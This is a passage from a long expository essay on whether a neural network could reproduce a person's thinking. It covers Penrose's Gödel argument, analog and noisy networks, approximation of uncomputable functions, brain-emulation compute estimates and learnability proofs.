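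Mathematicians also make mistakes. Penrose answers that if any of the procedures in A were wrong, someone would eventually discover the error. That may be true, but a network that approximates a real person has to reproduce that person's errors too, including those nobody has found yet. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what a machine can assert if the machine is sometimes inconsistent.

A more recent reply, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind, which concerns the system's actual derivations. On this view, the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than consistency requires. This weakens Lucas's claim that machines cannot establish their own consistency. But it does not let A finish the run in step 4, so answering Penrose's version still requires the other replies.

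John Burgess, quoted by Mark Bishop, observed that logicians do not all agree on where the fallacy lies. Martin Davis, one of the founders of computability theory, thought there was room for disagreement about whether mathematicians develop their theories by an algorithm, but that Gödel's theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute", according to *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work. That seems right. The argument's failure to show that human insight is uncomputable doesn't show that it is computable. The 2026 AI proofs of long-open problems show that computations can produce mathematics of the highest difficulty, but they don't settle whether every sound machine misses some truth that people can see.

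Penrose also proposes where in the brain the uncomputable process occurs. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose holds that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he placed these collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. Critics usually reply that warm, wet tissue would destroy such superpositions much too quickly. Physicists also have no complete theory of quantum gravity, so no established law supports the claim that the collapse is uncomputable.

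Lokhorst (2000), in *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, adds a biological difficulty. The human genome contains a finite amount of information, so it cannot be the source of an uncomputable ability. The source would have to be in physics or chemistry, which operate everywhere, and Lokhorst asks why only the brain should be able to use it. He compares this with Descartes's failure to explain why the brain is the only organ in touch with a soul. Penrose could reply that organisms often evolve to use physical effects that most matter does not use, but he would still have to explain how the brain uses an uncomputable one.

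### Weights with infinitely many digits

Some neural networks can, in theory, compute functions that no Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks with a fixed number of units, about 1,000 in their main construction. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if every weight is a rational number, but they can compute more if the weights can be any real numbers, and a single irrational weight is enough.

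The extra power comes from the weight's digits. If we number all computer programs, there is a binary number whose nth digit is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this number as a weight can solve the halting problem for program 100 by reading the hundredth digit, which it reaches by repeatedly doubling the number. Each doubling moves the digits one place to the left.

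Doubling also doubles any error in the weight. To read the hundredth digit correctly, the weight has to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰, and each further digit requires twice the accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that whoever builds the network must already have the uncomputable number, and so must have solved the halting problem first. A defender of the brain's special powers could say that the number occurs in nature without anyone computing it. But Siegelmann and Sontag themselves note, using the example of a mass on a spring, that replacing the exact physical constants with fractions would give the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time.

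Maass and Orponen showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such machines to the power of finite automata, which have a fixed, finite number of states. Gaussian noise is usually small but can occasionally be of any size. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with this noise in every unit cannot even reliably tell whether a string of 0s and 1s began with a 0, if the string can be of any length.

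To see why, suppose the same network reads two strings that differ only in their first symbol. That symbol makes the probabilities of the network's internal states differ between the two runs. Because the noise can push the network from any state into a common region of states, each step reduces this difference by at least a fixed fraction, c. After r steps, at most (1 − c)^r of it remains. If c is 1%, less than 1% remains after 500 steps. Eventually too little remains for the network to give the right answer with the required reliability. For long enough strings, only the last few symbols can affect the answer.

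The theorem is consistent with people remembering the first word of a conversation, because c may be so small that forgetting takes longer than a lifetime. Digital computers also contain noisy parts, and they can keep files for years for the same reason. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, as does the claim that analog networks surpass Turing machines. Maass and Sontag also showed that feedforward networks can resist this noise if their weights are large enough to push each unit firmly to one end of its range. So realistic noise removes the theoretical advantage of exact weights without making networks useless.

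### Approximating a function that nobody can compute

Even if Penrose is right and a person's transition function is not computable, a network running on an ordinary computer might still be able to approximate it, because the universal approximation theorem doesn't require the function to be computable. The usual debate assumes that no such network could.

A function can meet those conditions and still not be computable. One example, defined on the inputs from 0 to 1, has a smooth bump between 1/2 and 1, another between 1/3 and 1/2, another between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on without end. Bump number m has height 1/m if program m eventually stops, and zero if it runs forever. The function is continuous, even at 0, because the bumps' heights shrink towards zero as the inputs do. It is not computable, because computing the height of every bump would solve the halting problem.

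A network can stay within 0.01 of this function everywhere if it gets the first 100 bumps right and leaves out the rest, which are all lower than 0.01. Each of the first 100 bumps is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. We could write down the recipe for a network for each pattern, and one of these networks would be correct. It would be an ordinary finite network with fractions for weights, and a laptop could run it.

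The right network exists for each tolerance, but there is no general way to find it. With luck and ingenuity, mathematicians might settle all 100 cases, but a tolerance of 0.001 would require 1,000 answers, and no single procedure finds the right network for every tolerance. This is what it means for a continuous function like this one to be uncomputable, even though each approximation to it is computable.

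An uncomputable brain process would therefore not by itself refute P2, which says only that a suitable network exists. It would be a much greater problem for anyone hoping to derive that network from the laws of physics. Training on examples might still find a good network, but no general calculation from those laws could guarantee it.

This defense can fail if the transition function has jumps, because a person's thinking might regularly depend on the states near a jump that a network gets wrong.

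The argument also fails if thinking depends on unlimited precision. No finite network reproduces all the bumps exactly, and a tolerance of 0.01 would be far too loose for a person whose next thought depended on the millionth digit of some voltage. Physics gives some reason to doubt that brains are like this. Lokhorst cites a bound, derived by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, on how much information a region of limited size and energy can contain. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms, treated as a ball with a radius of 7 centimetres, Lokhorst's formula gives at most about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. However, the bound comes from the physics of black holes, and a complete theory of quantum gravity might revise it.

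Finally, the rescue fails over unlimited time. A network with fractions for weights, run in a loop forever without random inputs, is an ordinary computation, so it cannot correctly answer an endless series of halting problems. If an immortal mathematician could do that, no such network would match the mathematician forever. Some proposals would fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, but the most physically realistic one that Copeland and Shagrir describe needs a huge rotating black hole.

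In a 1967 passage that Lokhorst quotes, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that one could in principle build a machine that behaved in every respect like a particular man for his whole lifetime. A lifetime is finite, so if we record what a person senses and does only to some limited precision, only finitely many histories are possible. A finite table could then list the person's response to each history, or the probability of each response. A program can store any such table with the probabilities rounded, even one that describes a mathematician with uncomputable insight.

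## How large would the network have to be?

A table of a person's responses to every possible history would be finite, but too large to fit in the universe. A network of steps and bumps would also be too large, because each extra input multiplies the number of bumps it needs.

The pendulum had two inputs, its angle and its speed. If we divide the range of each into ten parts, we get 10 × 10 = 100 cells. Storing one answer per cell gives the next state to roughly one part in ten. A third input would raise the number of cells to 1,000, and d inputs need 10^d. A function of 100 inputs therefore needs 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

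*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10⁷⁸. A person contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms, and even if a single number described each atom, the grid would have 10^(10²⁸) cells. Writing that number out at a billion zeros a second would take about 300 billion years.

A cleverer design can't avoid the problem for functions in general, as Lin and colleagues show by counting. Three yes/no questions have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign a yes or a no to each set, so specifying one of them takes 8 bits. With n questions it takes 2^n bits, and for n = 260 that is more bits than the universe has atoms. A network's weights would have to store those bits. The same count applies to polynomials, tables and any other way of writing a function down.

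If a person's transition function were like most functions, then, P2 would be true only of networks that no amount of matter could hold.

### What locality saves

Physical things directly affect only what is next to them. In a ring of 1,000 pendulums, each joined by springs to its two neighbours, the state of the whole ring is a list of 2,000 numbers. A grid that divides the range of each number into ten intervals would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells. But over a short enough moment, each pendulum's motion depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. That is six numbers, so its grid needs only a million cells. A thousand such grids have a billion cells in total, few enough to store on a phone. If the pendulums are identical, a single grid of a million cells works for all of them.

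A network can have the same layout, with one small subnetwork for each pendulum. Doubling the ring then doubles the size of the network instead of squaring the number of cells. To follow the ring for longer, we run the network in a loop, and the total computation is roughly the number of parts times the number of steps. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a longer run needs more computation but no more weights. A feedforward network would need new layers for each step, which means about 2.5 trillion sets of layers for 80 years of one-millisecond steps.

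A nerve fibre can run from the brain far down the spine, but a signal moves along it from one stretch of membrane to the next, so over a short time step only neighbouring stretches affect each other.

A network can also be much smaller if the system it models has identical parts. Lin and colleagues consider the air pressure at a microphone at n successive moments. A fairly simple description that allows any two moments to be related has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 adjustable numbers, or about 500,000 for a thousand moments. It needs only a few thousand if only neighbouring moments affect each other directly, and only three if the same rule also holds at every moment. Every ion channel of a given type in a brain likewise obeys the same rule, so a network could store that rule once and apply it to every such channel.

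### Small functions inside large ones

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general version of this idea. They call a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down into a manageable number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. To approximate such a function of d inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) adjustable numbers, while a deep network whose layout follows the breakdown needs only about d/ε². With 100 inputs and a tolerance of one tenth, the two figures are 10¹⁰⁰ and 10,000. The second is roughly 99 × 100, because combining 100 inputs two at a time takes 99 small functions, and each needs about 100 cells, as the pendulum did.

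*Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), a review of this research, gives multiplication as an example of a function that gains from depth and addition as one that doesn't. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers together. For 100 numbers, that is about 10³⁰ units. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, using four units for each multiplication, or about 400 in all. Four units are enough because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, which reduces multiplication to squaring, and units can square numbers because any smooth curve is close to a parabola over a short stretch where it bends.

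The multiplication example also shows that greater accuracy doesn't always require more units. A tolerance of one tenth is too loose for a simulated person. In the earlier calculation, matching the odds for a day of millisecond steps required an accuracy of about one in ten billion, and at that tolerance 1/ε² is 10²⁰ for every small function. But the four multiplying units can reach any accuracy without extra units, as long as their weights have enough digits. The same is true of any fixed polynomial, and Lin and colleagues point out that the basic equations of physics tend to be polynomials of low degree. So as the tolerance shrinks, a deep network that follows smooth physical laws can grow much more slowly than 1/ε².

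According to the 2016 review, nobody had rigorously explained why the functions people meet in practice should break down into small functions with a few inputs each. Danhofer and colleagues have since proved that every efficiently computable function does. A function is efficiently computable if some program can compute it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such a program can be rewritten as a circuit of simple gates, which serve as the small functions. If an ordinary program could efficiently compute a person's transition function from one millisecond to the next, a deep network whose size grows manageably could compute it too.

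Physics bears on that "if". The person's 10²⁸ atoms already produce what the person does in the next millisecond. By Lokhorst's formula, a brain contains at most about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The laws that act on them are short, and Lin and colleagues count 32 parameters in the standard model of particle physics. Together, the starting state and the laws specify everything the brain will do, or the probability of it. This is a huge amount of information, but far less than 10^(10²⁸). It doesn't follow that an ordinary computer can apply the laws quickly. For quantum systems, the known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

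A network also doesn't have to be accurate for every arrangement of 10²⁸ atoms, since almost none of those arrangements is a living person. Petersen and Zech treat functions on manifolds (smooth, lower-dimensional surfaces inside a larger space) as another case in which networks can handle many inputs.

### The affordable network needs a map

The layout of the smaller network described by Danhofer and colleagues has to follow the way the function breaks down into parts. Someone therefore has to know which parts of the person affect which others, or this has to be discovered through training. The universal approximation theorem seemed to let a defender of the argument ignore what goes on inside a person, but a defender who relies on this smaller network can't.

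Training may fail to find a small network even when one exists. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and others, which assumes, as much of cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to do but hard to undo. If so, small circuits can compute some functions that no efficient method can learn from examples of inputs and outputs alone. These functions become learnable with examples for each of the smaller functions inside them. For a person, that would mean recording what individual cells or parts of cells receive and send out, as well as speech and movement.

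This is a worst case, and real networks often do much better. Training produces language models that work, even though nobody gives them a diagram of how sentences break down into parts. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), a response to Lin and colleagues, argues that the interesting question is how networks find useful functions when so few of the possible ones are useful. Still, success with language and images doesn't guarantee that training could find one particular person's function.

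Simulating a brain may also require less knowledge than it seems. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for simulating the brain, argue that one would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which the parts change, but would not need to understand why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is or how the whole produces intelligence. A defender of the physical version can therefore accept the need for a map and still hold that nobody has to explain thinking first.

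The behaviour version faces a harder problem because it covers only inputs and responses. Lin and colleagues warn that when we leave out some of the variables of a simple system, the relationship between the remaining ones is generally "a mess". A person's replies may be simple to compute using the brain's internal state and extremely complicated to compute without it. If so, any network of practical size that matched the replies would need internal variables that did much the same job as the brain's. Nobody has proved this, and some quite different route from input to response might take just as little computation.

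### How much detail?

The size of the network depends on what we count as a part of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at several levels of detail. They measured it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The table gives their estimates for a simulation that runs as fast as a living brain.

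| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| General quantum state | at least 10^(3 × 10²⁵) numbers | out of reach for any ordinary computer |
| Atoms | 10²⁶ atoms, with six numbers each for position and motion | 10⁴⁴ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ |
| Amounts of each protein and other chemicals | 10¹⁹ quantities | 10²⁶ |
| Neuron compartments | 10¹⁶ quantities | 10²² |
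| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |

The first two rows are extrapolations. Sandberg and Bostrom did not estimate the computing power for the quantum level, and the figure here assumes that each of 10²⁶ atoms has only two possible states. The figure for atoms assumes a thousand operations per particle and 10¹⁵ steps per second, as they did for molecules. A compartment is a short piece of a neuron with its own voltage and chemistry. A spiking neuron model leaves out the cell's shape and represents little more than when the cell fires.

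The roadmap also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. The dates ranged from 2019 to 2042 for the spiking model and from 2033 to 2068 for the compartment model. The earliest date was too optimistic. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a price of about $10,000 for a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that price, a million dollars bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the spiking model needed.

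Carlsmith's own estimates are lower than most of the roadmap's because they answer an easier question. Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software. One method added up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. A third used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. A machine could match the brain's performance on these tasks without resembling any particular person. The figures therefore support the claim that some affordable machine could think as well as a person, but they don't support B2 or P2, which are about copying a person.

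Seventeen years after the roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Its simpler case uses neurons that add up their inputs, leak a little charge and fire at a threshold. Simulating each one requires 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The more detailed case gives each neuron five compartments with realistic ion channels. At a thousand operations per compartment per millisecond, the neurons alone need about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

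Simulating synapses, the connections between neurons, often takes more computation than simulating the neurons themselves. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses once a millisecond takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, even if each update takes only one operation.

The roadmap's figure for compartments is much higher because it assumed about 10,000 per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues assume five and stress that five may be far too few. Both of their cases also leave out the slow changes in synapses that store new memories, so the simulated person could not remember the start of a long conversation the way the original would. They consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even a single neuron atom by atom for long enough to see it do anything useful.

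### What it takes to imitate one neuron

Locality doesn't immediately help with a whole neuron, because a cortical neuron has thousands of inputs. A table for 1,000 on-or-off inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Whether a small network can replace a neuron depends on how the neuron combines its inputs.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes an experiment that Beniaguev first published in 2021 with Idan Segev and Michael London. The three researchers took a detailed computer model of a large, branching neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it random input spikes and recorded more than 200 hours of simulated activity. They then trained neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the neuron would fire.

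For the simplest kind of model neuron, which only adds up its inputs, a network with one hidden unit was enough. For the detailed cell, the first network to succeed had seven layers, each with 128 channels (units that apply the same weights at every moment), and it used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network scored the firing one higher about 99.1% of the time. That is impressive, but the cell is silent in most milliseconds, so a network with this score can still predict false spikes and miss real ones.

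The network needed depth mainly because of one type of receptor, NMDA. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, so nearby inputs on a branch can strengthen each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well. The cell's branches act somewhat like small functions inside a larger one, as the theory of compositional functions would predict. Applying the same weights at every moment also mattered to the design's success, since a thorough search among ordinary fully connected networks, including deep ones, had failed.

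The result doesn't show that a neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network, because other networks with five to eight layers also met the researchers' standard, and a stricter or looser standard would change the number. The search might also have missed a smaller network that works. The target was a computer model of a neuron, and a living cell may be more complicated. Beniaguev later used the trained network as a stand-in for the cell to work out where synapses should go on its branches for it to perform a chosen calculation.

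Suppose every neuron in the brain needed its own copy of the seven-layer network. Each copy has at least 128 × 128 weights between one layer and the next, or nearly 100,000 in all, and uses every weight once a millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second, not counting the first layer's connections to the synapses. Many neurons are probably simpler than the one the network models, so the real requirement could be lower.

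### The machines of 2026

LineShine in Shenzhen is the fastest machine on the November 2026 list of the world's top supercomputers, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That is nominally about twice the roadmap's requirement for simulating spiking neurons.

AI data centres are much larger. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research company Epoch AI that put the two biggest sites together at the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 100,000 H100s, so the two sites could reach about 2 × 10²¹. The biggest known sites total the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is slightly more than the roadmap's figure for neuron compartments. The comparison is rough because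 these are peak rates for low-precision arithmetic, while the supercomputer ranking uses high precision.

Processing speed is no longer the main obstacle. A simulated brain has to keep its state in memory and send signals between thousands of chips, and memory and communication have both improved more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a US supercomputer from 2024. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold between the two, while memory rose only 540-fold.

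Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion simple neurons and largely guessed wiring. It used 14,000 graphics chips and took two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion simple neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about as many as in the human cortex. They extrapolated this from runs on up to 1,024 chips.

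More detailed simulations are smaller. Dueweke's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a biophysically realistic model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has nearly 9,000 times as many neurons.

All these figures are for running a network whose weights are already set. Finding the weights can take far more computation. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

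### Does the cost refute the argument?

If the argument claims that we could build a network that copies a person, the computing power required is a serious objection. We have enough to simulate a brain at the level of simple spiking neurons, but nobody knows whether that level is detailed enough. Simulating one second of a brain at the level of molecules would take all the biggest AI data centres together about 20 trillion years.

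But the premises are only that a large enough network would reproduce human thinking, however long it takes to build and whatever it costs. The network doesn't have to run as fast as the original either, because a slow simulation passes through the same states as a fast one. triclops200 made this point with the example of a bridge from Mexico to Europe.

This reply has a limit. If no physical device could ever hold the network, then the network is possible only in the sense that a number with 10^(10²⁸) digits is possible. A defender could still say that the network would think if it existed, but the claim would no longer be about any machine that could exist.

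The molecular simulation is within this limit. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes for each of 10²⁵ molecules, which is about 2.5 × 10²⁷ bits. No one knows how to build a memory that stores this much at one bit per atom, but if it were made of carbon, it would weigh only about 50 kilograms.

Energy is a bigger problem. By Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith uses to set an upper limit on the brain's computing, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10⁴³ operations erased a single bit, one simulated second would use as much energy as the world now consumes in nearly fifty years, though this is still a tiny fraction of what the Sun gives off in a day.

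An unstructured network with 10¹⁰⁰ units exceeds the limit, and so does an ordinary network that has to store the brain's general quantum state. A quantum computer could in principle represent that state with far fewer parts, but the function-approximation argument is about ordinary networks. If thinking depended on the full quantum state, the objection about size would become an objection of principle. A defender of the argument would then have to rely on the usual reply to Penrose, that superpositions don't last in warm, wet tissue.

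## What would the network be trained to match?

Even if a computer could run a large enough network, training could improve the network's weights only by comparing its outputs with the right ones. Someone would have to define the right outputs and collect enough examples of them, and training would then have to find weights that fit. These are separate problems, because a function can be well defined without anyone having data on it, and even plenty of data may not be enough for any practical method to recover the function.

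### Which function is a person's?

Someone asked for the capital of Australia may say Sydney, then say Canberra the next day after being corrected. The question is the same both times, so no function can map the question alone to the person's answer. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, calls a system static if the same input can never produce different outputs at different times, leaving aside chance and any changes that the inputs don't cause. People learn, so they are not static in the way a lookup table is.

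B1 handles this by making the person's history part of the input. Language models work similarly, since the software feeds them the whole conversation so far at each turn. Hoel objects that a device that also takes the history as input is no true substitute for a learner, who receives only the new question. The objection matters for Hoel's argument about consciousness, but B1 requires only a fixed rule, which can exist once the input includes the history.

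But a long history happens at most once, so almost the whole function concerns what the person would have said after a life that never took place. A defender can borrow a definition from the physical version, starting with the person's complete state at noon today. For every possible sequence of sights, sounds and other influences after noon, the laws of nature determine a response, or the odds of each response, and the function pairs each sequence with that response or those odds. Learning causes no difficulty for this definition, because it changes the person's state but not the laws. However, the definition makes the behaviour version depend on P1, a premise about physics that it seemed not to need.

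Hoel asks whether a human's function is "clearly definable" but assumes that it is, while noting that quantum processes in the brain might complicate matters. Even if the function is well defined, nobody could write it down by questioning the person, because hearing each question changes the person who answers the next.

Someone also has to decide which deviations count as errors. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asks anyone proposing a machine with a human's outputs which outputs they mean, and which sort of human. Do the outputs include blushes, pauses and typing mistakes? Whoever defines the loss has to settle this, and an obvious choice can be a bad one. Suppose the loss is the squared error in the sound wave of the person's voice. If a steady hum at 200 hertz starts 2.5 milliseconds late, its peaks line up with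 the original's troughs, and its squared error is four times that of silence. By this measure, a network that said nothing could score better than one that gave the right answer slightly late.

A better loss would ignore tiny delays and penalise wrong words. It would also have to treat "Sydney" as the correct output for a person who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. The physical version involves fewer choices because physics determines the next state, but someone still has to choose the level of detail and how much error to allow in each quantity.

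### What could anyone record?

For the physical version, the ideal training example would pair a person's complete state at one moment with their state a millisecond later. No instrument records either state. But tissue from other people could supply examples of the rules for how the state changes, because a given type of ion channel works in much the same way in everyone. Only the starting state has to come from the person being simulated.

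Behaviour is easier to record, but one lifetime provides relatively little of it. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day for 80 years produces about 440 million words, while today's language models train on trillions. Most of the person's words would concern ordinary situations, so the recording might not show how they would behave in a shipwreck.

Even a perfect recording doesn't single out one function. If the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 2, 4 and 6, the function might be 2x, or it might be 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives the same three outputs but turns 4 into 14 instead of 8. As van Rooij, Guest and colleagues point out in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations.

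They add that knowing the function wouldn't reveal the mechanism. Many different procedures can sort a list, and a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes could carry out any of them with the same result. This second kind of uncertainty isn't a problem for the behaviour version, because B3 concerns only responses. The first kind is a problem, because two functions that match everything the person has done so far may give different responses in the future.

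### A proof that training must fail

In practice, engineers rely on the training method to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others, and hope it favours the right one. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that no method can succeed in a practical amount of time when the target is human-like behaviour.

In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves like a human. The proof assumes for the sake of argument that human thought is computation and that a suitable program exists.

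The standard for success is very low. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show 5 of them in a given situation, a random guesser looks human 5% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as the length of the situation, n, grows. A margin of 1/n is enough, so for n = 1,000 the program has to look human 5.1% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

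The proof works by contradiction:

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a certain problem is hard. We receive examples from some source, each a string with a yes or a no attached, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to say which.
2. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Give it Hirahara's examples, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
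3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it finds can do so. The best program's score therefore tells us, with high probability, which case we are in.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently. The problem is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves NP-hard problems. So Ingenia has no such learning method.

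Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They argue that building the system piece by piece wouldn't help, because if the pieces could be made and joined efficiently, the whole system could be made efficiently too.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that the weak point is step 2. Hirahara's examples have nothing to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on them without contradiction. The proof excludes only a method that can learn from every source that an efficient program could generate. Goldreich and others had already shown in 1986 that no efficient method can do that, under the usual cryptographic assumption.

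To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even show that no method can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. For instance, finding the factors of a large number seems to be hard, but anyone can find a factor of a number that ends in 0.

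Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learning method can have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some kinds of function over others) that suits what it is learning. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. No one knows whether any design suits human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that such behaviour is learnable.

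One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is hard to learn. With pencil and paper, people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, and an observer who sees only the messages may be unable to learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that this failure is neither natural nor interesting, because we have withheld the key.

But withheld information is a common problem for a network meant to copy a particular person. Someone may know a password they have never said or typed in front of a recorder. A network trained on recordings of that person can't learn the password, however good the training method is. It would be right about nearly everything and still fall short of B2's "as closely as one likes". A network that started from the person's full physical state would have the password, because it is stored in the person's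 brain.

Even a repaired proof would leave B2 itself standing, since Ingenia's task comes with a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

### A target that keeps changing

Landgrebe and Smith also grant that a network could represent the function, writing in their October 2026 paper that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck". But they place three limits on what the universal approximation theorem can establish. The theorem doesn't show that training on finite data will produce the right weights. It applies to a fixed function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, while living things meet an open and shifting range of situations. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt for human behaviour.

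They argue that it is impossible to obtain an adequate model of the brain, mainly because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. They are strict materialists, so their doubts have nothing to do with a soul, and they do not call the brain uncomputable.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Water molecules in a still, sealed bottle are a standard example. In the long run, one molecule spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the bottle, and a snapshot of all the molecules shows the same even spread.

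As an example of a non-ergodic process, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets each factor about equally often, and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they lose about 10% every two rounds, which is a growth factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round.

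If four players start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds, they end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about 52 cents, while the average over all possible results is about $13,000, almost all of it from a few extremely lucky players.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training makes a network's average error small on past examples, but this is a reliable guide to future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of case turning up as often as before. In a non-ergodic world they don't, so a network that did very well in training may do badly later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence operates in such a world and that no sample of past behaviour can represent it adequately.

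We can test this argument on the gamble. A network trained on how often players held each amount of money during the first ten rounds will predict round 100 poorly, because by then most players hold amounts that were rare or absent before. The objection is correct for this network. Suppose we instead train a network on single rounds, with the wealth before the round as input and the odds of each possible change as output. Every round is another toss of the same coin, so a few hundred rounds are enough to learn that the two factors are about equally likely. When run in a loop, this second network reproduces both the growing average and the shrinking fortune of the typical player, including at round 100, for which it had no data.

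So a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a rule that a network can learn. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. But then their objection depends on there being no stable rule, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. At the level of physics, that claim is hard to accept, especially for a materialist, because the ion channels in a person's brain follow the same laws even when the person has an original idea.

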